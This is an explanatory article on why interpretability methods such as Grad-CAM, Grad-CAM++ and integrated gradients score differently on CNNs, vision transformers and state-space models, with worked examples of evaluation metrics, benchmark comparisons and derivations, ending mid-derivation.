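# Why the same interpretability method gives different quality results on different neural network architectures

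## What does it mean for an interpretability method to work well on a network?

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Its tools include heatmaps over an image, labels for single units inside a network, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and experiments that switch parts of a network off. Researchers usually design a tool for one kind of network and then apply it to others. They developed the heatmap methods on convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that most newer methods for analyzing a model's internals were developed on transformers, the design behind today's chatbots.

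An interpretability method that works well on one architecture can work poorly on another. Grad-CAM, a popular method, produces a heatmap showing how much each region of an image contributed to the predicted class. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,000 photographs and checked whether the hottest point of each map was inside a box around the object. It was for 98% of the images on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a "linear" form of attention that needs less computation, the figure was 55%, which is less than the 61% expected from a random point.

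To explain what went wrong, we need to know not only those figures but also how the two networks differ, what Grad-CAM needs from a network, and what the box test measures. The most important differences here are in the architecture, the fixed design of a network, which covers its types of layer, how they connect, and how the network produces its final output. The architecture does not include the weights, which are the numbers that training fills in.

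### From input to output in four architectures

All four kinds of network below compute in layers. The numbers that a layer puts out for a given input are its activations.

| Architecture | Activations between layers | How positions exchange information | Where the output comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (CNN) | A spatial grid with many channels | Small filters mix neighbouring positions | The average over the whole grid |
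| Vision transformer (ViT) | One vector per image patch, plus a class token | Attention between any two tokens | The class token |
| Language transformer | One vector per token of text | Attention to earlier tokens | The last token |
| State-space model | One vector per token, plus a state of fixed size | Only through the state, which moves forward | The last token |

A CNN slides small filters over the image. In ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the filters after the first layer cover at most 3×3 positions, so each layer spreads information only a short distance across the image. The grid of positions shrinks from 112×112 after the first layer to 7×7 at the end, while the number of channels grows to 2,048. Each final channel is a feature map that shows roughly where some pattern occurs. Global average pooling then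 replaces each map with its mean, and one linear layer turns the 2,048 means into class scores.

The pooling step comes from *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed it partly to prevent overfitting. It has a convenient side effect for anyone who wants a heatmap. Write A(k,p) for the activation of channel k at position p, and w(c,k) for the weight that links channel k to class c. Then, up to a constant,

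score(c) = Σₖ w(c,k) · (1/49) · Σₚ A(k,p).

The score is a sum over channels and positions, so the order of summation doesn't matter. Summing over channels first gives the exact contribution of each of the 49 positions to the score.

A vision transformer has no such decomposition. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original design, which cuts the image into patches and treats each patch like a word in a sentence. A 224×224 image with 16×16 patches gives 196 of them. A linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the smallest model), and a learned position vector marks its place. The sequence also includes the class token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

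The tokens then pass through layers of attention. Each token produces a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how strongly the first token draws on the second. A function called softmax turns these matches into weights that add up to one, and each token receives the weighted sum of the values. Any patch can draw on any other from the first layer on. After each attention step, a small network called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms every token separately. The classifier uses only the final class token, so the final patch vectors don't affect the score. Patches affect it only through information that moved into the class token earlier. The term "vision transformer" now also covers several later designs, including EfficientViT, that have no class token and end in a 7×7 grid much like a CNN's.

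A language transformer applies nearly the same layers to text, except that each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Its most useful property for interpretability is that every layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with the normalisation steps left out, the stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers 1 to ℓ,

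where h(0) is the embedding of the input. A final matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token. Since that vector is a sum of identifiable parts, a researcher can ask what each part put in. ViTs have the same running sum. ResNets add shortcuts too, but the size of their grid and the number of channels change between stages, so no single sum runs from one end of the network to the other.

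State-space models do without attention. The best known is Mamba, by Gu and Dao (2023). Each layer carries a state h forward through the text and updates it at every token:

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t), and the output is y(t) = C·h(t).

In Mamba, the effective values of A, B and C depend on the current token, which lets the layer keep some tokens and drop others. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case the update reduces to h(t) = (1−g)·h(t−1) + g·x(t), where g is a gate between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. A gate of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a gate of 1 replaces it with the current input. After ten tokens with a gate of 0.1, about 35% of the earlier content remains (0.9 to the tenth power).

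A transformer stores keys and values for the entire context, whereas Mamba compresses the context into a fixed-size state and computes no attention weights between tokens. The remaining steps are more familiar. In the Mamba-2 language model that *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes, the layer multiplies what it reads from the state by another input-dependent term and projects the result down, then an MLP and a linear layer produce the next-token prediction. Mamba blocks also have residual connections, so tools that work on the residual stream can at least be applied.

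### What the methods take in and give out

An attribution method takes a trained network, an input and an output of interest, and returns a score for each part of the input, such as a pixel, patch or word. There are several ways to compute these scores, and each relies on something different in the network.

Gradient methods compute how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. This is a good guide to importance only where changing a pixel slightly and removing it completely have similar effects. Class-activation methods such as Grad-CAM form a weighted sum of late feature maps. They work well only if each cell in those maps represents its own region of the image and the score is roughly a weighted average over cells, as it is in ResNet-50. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and takes the class token's row. A CNN has no attention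 matrices, so attention rollout is undefined for it.

Perturbation methods seem safer because they don't use a network's internals, but their results still depend on how the network responds to altered inputs. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) cover random parts of an image many times and score each pixel by the average class probability over the runs in which it stayed visible. They present the method as suitable for any architecture, but networks differ in how sensibly they respond to a partly covered image.

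*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels the hidden units of a CNN with concepts. It uses a broad collection of images in which concepts such as objects, parts, textures and colours are marked, and scores how well each unit's activity lines up with each concept. This gives a unit a label and a measure of how well the label fits. The labels describe the network well only if single units, rather than combinations of many, represent concepts. Bau and colleagues treated that as an open question and compared single units with random linear combinations of units.

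A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations from many examples labeled with the right answers, then measure its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the approach for language models, where the property might be a part of speech. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a readable form, but not that the model uses it. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because the information may be missing, in a form that a linear classifier cannot read, or somewhere else in the model. Where else it could be depends on the architecture. For example, a researcher who probes a Mamba layer's output for the last token has not examined the layer's much larger recurrent state.

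Ablation removes or overwrites part of the input or network, such as a unit or an attention head, and measures how the output changes. Barez and colleagues use ablation to define two scores, necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right, but only 30% after one group of attention heads is ablated. The group's necessity is 1 − 0.30/0.90, or about 0.67. If the model gets 45% right when everything except the group is overwritten, the group's sufficiency is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. Circuit analysis uses many such tests to find a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out some behaviour. Ablation can underestimate a component's importance when the network is redundant, because a second route can take over and the output then changes little.

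### Quality measures on a four-patch image

Faithfulness is how well an explanation tracks what drives the model's output. The usual tests of faithfulness for heatmaps are the deletion and insertion curves of Petsiuk and colleagues. In an invented example, a picture of a car is cut into four patches: A holds the front of the car, B the road, C the back of the car, and D the sky. The network gives "car" a probability of 0.90, and a heatmap gives the patches scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, in that order.

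The deletion test greys out the patches from most to least important and records the probability after each step. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred picture and restores the patches in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the curve of probability against the share of patches changed.

| Test and order | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
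|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A-B-C-D | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Deletion, D-C-B-A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Insertion, A-B-C-D | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Insertion, D-C-B-A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The first area is 0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05/2) = 0.29. A good map makes the probability drop early under deletion and recover early under insertion, so lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. The heatmap's order scores better than the reversed order on both.

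Both scores lie between 0 and 1, but they may not be comparable across studies because some studies stop the curve after 50%, 30% or even 3.6% of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). The scores depend only on the order of the patches, as Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022). A nearly flat map with values 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 would get the same scores as the one above.

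*EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that maps which did well on deletion did badly on insertion, and vice versa, although both test the same property. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that outscores leading methods on existing faithfulness metrics. Faithfulness correlation, an alternative, covers random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total attribution with the resulting drop in the output. It still requires choosing what to cover the pixels with.

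Localisation is how much of the map falls on the object that the label names. The Pointing Game, the test in the Grad-CAM case above, counts a hit if the map's highest point lies inside the object's box. In the car picture the peak is on patch A, so it is a hit. A random point would also hit half the time, because the car fills two of the four patches, so a Pointing Game score means little without its random baseline. The stricter energy-based version used by Nishankar and colleagues measures the share of the whole map that falls within the object's exact outline. If the car fills its two patches, that share is 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65.

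The missing 0.35 need not be an error. If the network uses the road as evidence for a car, a faithful map must put weight on the road, which lowers its localisation score. Petsiuk and colleagues gave this example as a reason to prefer deletion and insertion. Localisation measures how well a map agrees with a human's idea of the relevant region, which is useful to know but differs from faithfulness to the network.

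Robustness is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. Max-Sensitivity, a common measure, adds small disturbances to the image and records the largest change in the map, so lower is better. A map that looked the same for every picture would get a perfect score, so it is useful to also scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* cites work showing that many gradient-based maps barely change under this test, and such maps can hardly be explaining the network.

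### Three reasons for a poor score

When a method scores well on one architecture and badly on another, the cause may be that an assumption behind the method has failed. For example, Grad-CAM assumes that the score is an average over a grid, but some networks compute their output from a class token. Such a network may still be entirely possible to explain, but doing so requires a different method or new rules for the old one.

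Another possibility is that the model's computation is itself harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Dissection will fail to find one clean label for such a neuron because the neuron does not represent a single concept. A better labelling procedure would not help, but analysing something other than single neurons, such as a direction across many neurons, might.

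The quality test can also be at fault. Grey squares themselves might disrupt a second network, so that greying out the empty sky in the car picture cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.45. Greying the patches in the reversed order now gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, an area of 0.31, while the right order still gives 0.29. The test therefore gives a good map and its opposite nearly the same score, although neither map has changed.

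Removing part of an image to test an explanation can itself distort a network's output, and the effect varies by architecture. A CNN's filters slide over the whole image, so a removed region must still contain some pixel values, and those values also affect the prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this distortion missingness bias. A ViT processes an image as a set of tokens, some of which can be left out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly masked images that ViTs still classify correctly when the masked tokens are dropped, but that ResNet-50 misclassifies. A deletion test that uses grey squares on the CNN and dropped tokens on the ViT therefore applies a different procedure to each network. Using grey squares on both would make the procedure the same, but its side effects could still differ.

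Researchers can check the three reasons with different experiments. To check the test, they can keep the map fixed and change how the test removes things, or use another measure. To check the method's assumption, they can keep the network and the test fixed and try a method that doesn't rely on it. If methods with quite different assumptions all fail on several tests, an illegible model becomes the more likely explanation, although it is hard to rule out that an untried method would work better.

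Nishankar and colleagues make some of these comparisons for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also does poorly on EfficientViT-B2 when they score it against the object's exact outline, so the box does not explain the poor result. On the same network, integrated gradients put its peak inside the box in 90% of images. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and does not need a late feature map. These results suggest that the problem lies more in Grad-CAM's assumptions than in a lack of usable evidence about location in the network.

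## Do rankings of attribution methods carry over from CNNs to vision transformers?

Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT-B2 comes from a larger comparison, in which Nishankar and colleagues ranked 13 attribution methods on each of eight pretrained image classifiers. The rankings agree only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.35, so a method that did well in studies of CNNs may not do as well on a vision transformer. Most of the disagreement comes from two of the methods, and some of it comes from the test.

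### Thirteen methods on eight networks

ResNet-50 is the only CNN among the eight networks. ViT-B/16 is the original vision transformer, which uses a class token. Swin-B computes attention inside small windows that shift from layer to layer, PVT-v2-B2 shrinks the keys and values before computing attention, and MaxViT-S combines attention within local blocks with attention over a sparse grid across the whole image. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with transformer layers. EfficientViT-B1 and EfficientViT-B2 use linear attention.

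| Family | Methods | Basis of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, SmoothGrad, VarGrad | How the class score responds to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; VarGrad takes its variance |
| Class activation | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | A weighted sum of late feature maps |
| Attention | Attention rollout, AttnLRP | Attention weights, or relevance passed backwards through the attention layers |
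| Perturbation | Occlusion, RISE, LIME | Changes in the output when parts of the image are covered |

Nishankar and colleagues ran every method on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines, and always explained the class that the network predicted. They took the absolute value of each map, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and applied the same quality tests with the same settings. They ran the two attention methods only on ViT-B/16, because the other networks have no class token for rollout to start from and AttnLRP has no rules for their kinds of attention. That leaves 11 methods to compare across all eight networks.

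### How far the rankings agree

The rankings come from the Pointing Game, the box test used for Grad-CAM earlier. These are the scores of four methods on four of the networks:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

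On ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, Integrated Gradients is barely better than the random baseline of 0.61, but on EfficientViT-B2 it does nearly as well as on the CNN. Grad-CAM has the opposite pattern. Which methods fail therefore depends on the transformer, so transformers are not simply harder to explain than CNNs.

To measure the agreement between two networks, Nishankar and colleagues used the Spearman correlation. It compares each method's rank on one network with its rank on the other. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, then, apart from a small correction for ties,

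ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A correlation of 1 means that the methods have the same order on both networks, 0 means that the order on one doesn't help predict the order on the other, and −1 means that the order is reversed. The average correlation across all 28 pairs of the eight networks is 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Randomly shuffled rankings give 0.00 ± 0.06, so the rankings agree somewhat. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is 0.17.

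The published scores are enough to calculate the correlations for the other pairs. ResNet-50 has a correlation of 0.82 with PVT-v2, 0.73 with Swin-B, 0.48 with ViT-B/16 and −0.15 with EfficientViT-B1. Swin-B and EfficientViT-B1, both transformers, have a correlation of −0.34, which is lower than any of these. The split between CNNs and transformers therefore explains rather little of the variation in these correlations.

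A better explanation is that Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ behave differently from the other methods. Grad-CAM ties for first place on ResNet-50 and comes last on EfficientViT-B2. Together the two methods account for about three quarters of the squared rank differences between those networks. Without them, the correlation for this pair rises from 0.17 to 0.87, and the average over all 28 pairs rises from 0.35 to 0.60, though ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B1 still reach only 0.33. Results on other networks are therefore fairly useful for choosing among gradient and perturbation methods, but anyone considering Grad-CAM needs to check how it performs on their own network.

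Even 0.60 may understate how well the rankings agree. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods score between 0.92 and 0.98. With 1,000 images, a score of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.007, so the order among these eight is partly due to chance. This tends to lower the agreement between rankings even if architecture makes no difference.

### Boxes against outlines

The scores on ResNet-50 are close together because the box test is easy. In the version of the Pointing Game that Nishankar and colleagues used, the target is the smallest upright rectangle around the object. This rectangle covers 59% of the picture on average, so a random point lands in it about six times in ten, and it usually includes the centre. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) credits the Pointing Game to Zhang and colleagues (2018) and its energy-based variant to Wang and colleagues (2020).

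This kind of test favors compact maps. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM produces a 7×7 grid, which the software enlarges 32 times in each direction into a smooth blob. If the blob sits near the middle of the picture, its peak will almost always be inside the rectangle, and nothing else about the map affects the score. Grad-CAM's perfect 1.00 on Swin-B therefore means only that the peak never left a large central region.

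The energy-based Pointing Game, the share of the whole map inside the object's exact outline, is harder to satisfy. A uniform map scores the object's share of the picture, which is 0.18 on average. Nishankar and colleagues computed this score for six gradient and class-activation methods, and these are four of them:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
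| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

The highest score on any of the eight networks is 0.60, so even the best maps put about 40% of their total weight outside the object. Grad-CAM also loses most of its lead, with VarGrad beating it on three networks and tying with it on two. Grad-CAM does badly on EfficientViT in both tests, so this failure is the best-supported localisation result in the benchmark.

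The outline test also has biases. One cell of a 7×7 grid is 32 pixels wide, so a coarse map spills over the edge of the object even when it highlights the right cells. A network that uses the background as evidence should also score lower, as in the earlier example of the car and the road.

The choice of test also changes how similar two networks look. Across the six methods with outline scores, ResNet-50's rank correlation is 0.82 with ViT-B/16 and −0.09 with EfficientViT-B2. Six methods are very few, but the contrast fits the view that linear attention causes more problems for attribution methods than the transformer architecture in general does.

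### Stability and faithfulness

Max-Sensitivity (lower is more stable) varies far more between networks than localisation does. Grad-CAM++ scores 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 0.21 on Swin-B, but 17.2 on ViT-B/16, where attention mixes all the patches at once. The cause is division by a quantity that can come close to zero, which the next section explains. VarGrad scores 0.61 on ResNet-50 and 73.5 on Swin-B.

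A few extreme images account for much of these averages. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test for the two class-activation methods on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a mean of 18.1 but a median of 2.0, and the worst image reached 523. The median for plain Grad-CAM was 0.24, so Grad-CAM++ is still less stable there, but by a factor of about eight rather than hundreds. The measurement also depends on the implementation. Grad-CAM's average on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27 in the repeat because the second run used different code and read from a different layer. This gap between two implementations of one method is as large as many of the gaps between methods.

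Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method. Attention rollout has the best stability score on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its maps are nearly flat and its peak falls inside the box in only 64% of images. RISE is among the most stable methods on every network, but its maps are the most diffuse. More computation doesn't reliably help either. SmoothGrad has the best average rank in the Pointing Game and takes about 0.02 seconds per image, while Occlusion takes 11 seconds.

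Faithfulness correlation did not distinguish between the methods, whose average scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.09. Nishankar and colleagues applied a Friedman test, which ranks the methods within each network and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than expected by chance. It gave p = 0.57, meaning that if all the methods were equally good, differences at least this large would appear about 57% of the time.

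The test's settings probably explain much of the null result. The test covered random sets of 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than 0.5%, and covering so few scattered pixels may hardly affect a classifier. It also used only 20 sets per image. With 20 draws, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for single images varied by a similar amount, 0.22 to 0.25. The null result therefore mainly shows that the test produces noise at these settings, and it is weak evidence that the methods are equally faithful.

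A second measure, the faithfulness estimate, came closer to showing a significant difference between the methods (p = 0.055 after correction for five tests). Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on it with ResNet-50 and −0.09 with MaxViT-S. The benchmark therefore provides considerable evidence about which areas the maps highlight and how stable the maps are, but little about whether they reflect what determines the network's output.

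Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed and only one or two networks of each design, which limits all of these results. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size may explain part of any difference, and the study draws conclusions only about which combinations fail, not by how much. For the five networks other than ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, 53 of the 55 Pointing Game scores for the shared methods are multiples of 0.02, such as 0.88 or 0.90. A sample of 50 images would produce that pattern, and a sample of 1,000 almost never would. If some scores rest on fewer images than stated, the small gaps between scores are even weaker evidence, but Grad-CAM's drop from 0.98 to 0.55 is too large to be an accident of sampling.

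### What other benchmarks found

Two earlier benchmarks that include both CNNs and a vision transformer reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 methods using 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For two-dimensional images, they used two CNNs, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and DeiT, a close relative of the original ViT. They report that rankings "typically generalize well" across architectures, except for those of class-activation methods and of layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs different rules on transformers. The exception for class-activation methods matches the pattern in Nishankar and colleagues' scores, though the two groups used largely different tests.

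Klein and colleagues also show how much a ranking can depend on the measure. One attention-based method ranked first of 17 on three faithfulness measures and last on another, so a study that used only one or two measures could have ranked it first or last.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) designed the test in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* for comparisons between networks. They divide the image into 16 patches, delete one at a time, and record how far the class score falls. The quality score is the rank correlation between these drops and the patches' attributions. Before testing, they fine-tune the network on images, half of which have a patch missing, so that it is trained on inputs with blank patches. This removes much of the distortion that deletion tests otherwise introduce.

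With this test, Hesse and colleagues found that attribution methods score highest on VGG-16, an older CNN, lower on ResNet-50 and lowest on ViT-B/16, while the methods' order stays "fairly stable". The top methods do vary somewhat, with Grad-CAM and a variant of it tending to lead on networks where scores are high, and Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline on networks where scores are low. None of the networks they tested uses linear attention, so their result doesn't contradict the collapse on EfficientViT.

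Their work also raises a doubt about the protocol of Nishankar and colleagues, who discard the sign of every attribution. On ResNet-50, doing so lowers the score of the best version of Integrated Gradients from 0.26 to 0.13. Grad-CAM's score doesn't change, because its maps have no negative values. The protocol may therefore have put some gradient methods at a disadvantage.

A newer study reverses the Pointing Game's ranking of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/16. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, tested the model on 50,000 ImageNet pictures with deletion and insertion, averaging over black, grey and blurred replacements. Grad-CAM came last of all the methods on both tests. It scored 0.29 on deletion against 0.19 for Integrated Gradients (lower is better), and 0.50 on insertion against 0.55 (higher is better). In the Pointing Game, Grad-CAM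 came first and Integrated Gradients was close to chance. Different implementations may be part of the reason, but a method also needs only one well-placed peak to do well in the Pointing Game, whereas its deletion and insertion scores depend on how it orders all the pixels.

On ResNet-50, by contrast, Hesse and colleagues found that Grad-CAM scored far above Integrated Gradients on a standard deletion test (0.54 versus 0.16, higher is better). The two studies used different procedures, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that Grad-CAM's advantage on CNNs does not carry over to a plain ViT on deletion tests, whereas the Pointing Game shows hardly any loss.

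*Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2023) suggests that ViTs and CNNs use much of the same evidence, even though their attribution maps differ. One experiment used a method called soundness saliency to select the important regions for a ViT, then showed only those regions to two CNNs. Accuracy fell from 76% to 72% on one CNN and from 77% to 73% on the other. With regions that Grad-CAM selected on the ViT, the CNNs reached only about 44%, and the ViT itself fell from 90% to 59%. Soundness saliency was therefore the better method for both the ViT and the CNNs. However, the shape of a cut-out region can itself reveal the class.

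Rankings already differ among CNNs, so the 0.35 should be compared with the agreement between CNNs rather than with perfect agreement. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight methods on several CNNs by removing pixels. They compared three of the networks in pairs, on three sets of images and with two orders of removal. The rank correlation exceeded 0.8 in only 2 of the 18 comparisons, although the rankings hardly changed between late checkpoints of one training run. Nishankar and colleagues included only one CNN, so their data cannot separate the agreement lost by moving to transformers from the agreement that would be lost by moving to any other network.

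The same problem affects rankings of the networks themselves, which can change with the attribution method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, fine-tuned three CNNs on chest X-rays and measured how much the highlighted regions before and after fine-tuning overlapped. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 led, with 0.69 against 0.64 for InceptionV3. All three networks classified the X-rays almost equally well, and the comparison used only images that all three classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning.

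## Why do class-activation and gradient maps break on some image models?

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ account for most of the disagreement between the rankings that Nishankar and colleagues report. Both methods are short formulas, so much of their behaviour follows from algebra. The few operations between the feature map that the method uses and the class score seem to matter most. Attention earlier in the network seems to matter less, although Nishankar and colleagues give it as the cause.

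### Grad-CAM on a 2×2 grid

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the activations A(k,p) of one layer, where k is the channel and p the position, and from the score y of one class. The gradient g(k,p) is the rate at which y changes with A(k,p). Averaging it over the Z positions gives each channel one weight, and the map is the weighted sum of the channels:

α(k) = (1/Z) · Σₚ g(k,p), and map(p) = ReLU( Σₖ α(k) · A(k,p) ).

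ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which keeps only evidence for the class. Without it, the error in Selvaraju and colleagues' localisation test rose from 60% to 75%.

A hypothetical network has two channels and a 2×2 grid, followed by average pooling and a linear layer with weight 2 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
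| Channel 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM before the ReLU | 2.00 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Actual contributions if a class token takes 70% from bottom right | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 2.80 | 3.60 |

The channel means are 2 and 1, so the class score is 2·2 − 1·1 = 3. Each cell contributes a quarter of its value to its channel's mean, so the gradient is 0.5 everywhere in channel 1 and −0.25 everywhere in channel 2. Averaging the gradients within each channel loses nothing because they are already equal. The Grad-CAM values add up to the class score of 3, and each value is its cell's true contribution to that score.

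Suppose a class token replaces the pooling and takes 70% of its information from the bottom right cell and 10% from each of the others. The score becomes 3.6, of which 2.8 comes from the bottom right. The gradients in channel 1 are now 1.4 at the bottom right and 0.2 elsewhere, but their average is still 0.5, and the average in channel 2 is still −0.25. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map as before, with its peak at the top left, which contributed only 0.8 to the score.

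In a real transformer the attention weights also depend on the patches. Let a(p) be the attention weight of patch p, s(p) the score that the patch would give alone, w(k) the classifier's weight for channel k, and u(k) the effect of channel k on the attention match. For a single attention head, differentiating through the softmax gives

g(k,p) = a(p) · [ w(k) + (s(p) − y) · u(k) ].

The score y is the attention-weighted average of the s(p), so the second term sums to zero over all patches. The averaged gradient is again w(k)/Z, whatever the attention weights are. The cancellation is only approximate in ViT-B/16 because it has 12 heads per layer, a class token that also attends to itself, and an MLP after the attention. Nishankar and colleagues credit the same averaging with keeping Grad-CAM stable. The averaging also makes the map lose information about how much the class token attended to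 each patch.

A patch that shows part of a dog may contain strong evidence for "dog" even if it contributed little to the class token. This would explain why Grad-CAM's peak on ViT-B/16 usually falls on the object, but its ranking of pixels does badly in deletion tests.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows the same problem in CNNs that skip the pooling and give every position its own classifier weights. The paper's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and activation at each position before summing over channels, which gives each position's exact contribution for any CNN that ends in a single linear layer. On versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without pooling, Grad-CAM differed from those contributions for all 20 object classes. On chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for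 two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

Grad-CAM nevertheless overlapped the objects slightly better than HiResCAM on the ResNet-34 version (31.8% against 29.1%), apparently because its highlighted areas are larger. The less faithful of two maps can therefore score higher on a localisation test.

### The choice of layer

Grad-CAM also depends on which layer supplies the activations. Selvaraju and colleagues found that in AlexNet and VGG-16, two older CNNs, the maps localise progressively worse at earlier layers. Units in these layers respond to local features in small areas of the image, and much of the computation that identifies the object happens in later layers.

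Grad-CAM does not work on the last layer of ViT-B/16, because the classifier does not use the final patch vectors, so their gradients are zero. Nishankar and colleagues instead used the normalised input of the last transformer block for this network, and the final feature map for the other seven. They chose these layers by common practice and did not search for better ones. A difference between Grad-CAM results on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B may therefore come from the choice of layer as well as the architecture.

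### Where the Grad-CAM++ weights come from

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to fix a weakness of the plain average. Suppose three channels detect parts of the same object, and they are active at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions. If the gradient is 1 at the active positions and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller parts fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ instead gives every position its own coefficient α(k,p) and counts only positive gradients:

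w(k) = Σₚ α(k,p) · ReLU( g(k,p) ).

To find the coefficients, Chattopadhyay and colleagues require that the weighted channels reproduce a class score Y, so that Y = Σₖ w(k)·S(k), where S(k) is the sum of channel k's activations. They leave out the ReLU, treat the coefficients as constants and differentiate twice with respect to one activation. With primes for derivatives, this gives

Y″ = 2α·Y″ + α·S·Y‴, and therefore α = Y″ / (2Y″ + S·Y‴).

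They then set Y = exp(y), where y is the ordinary score before the softmax. If only linear and ReLU layers come after the feature map, y has no curvature of its own, and each differentiation of Y just brings down another factor of g. So Y″ = exp(y)·g² and Y‴ = exp(y)·g³. The exponentials cancel, and for any nonzero gradient

α = g² / (2g² + S·g³) = 1 / (2 + S·g).

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found the closed form in most implementations but doubt its derivation. The derivation has far more unknown coefficients than equations, and the coefficients are not really constants, because they depend on the activations. The choice of exp(y) is also arbitrary, since Y = exp(λy) for any positive λ would be just as legitimate and would give 1/(2 + λ·S·g).

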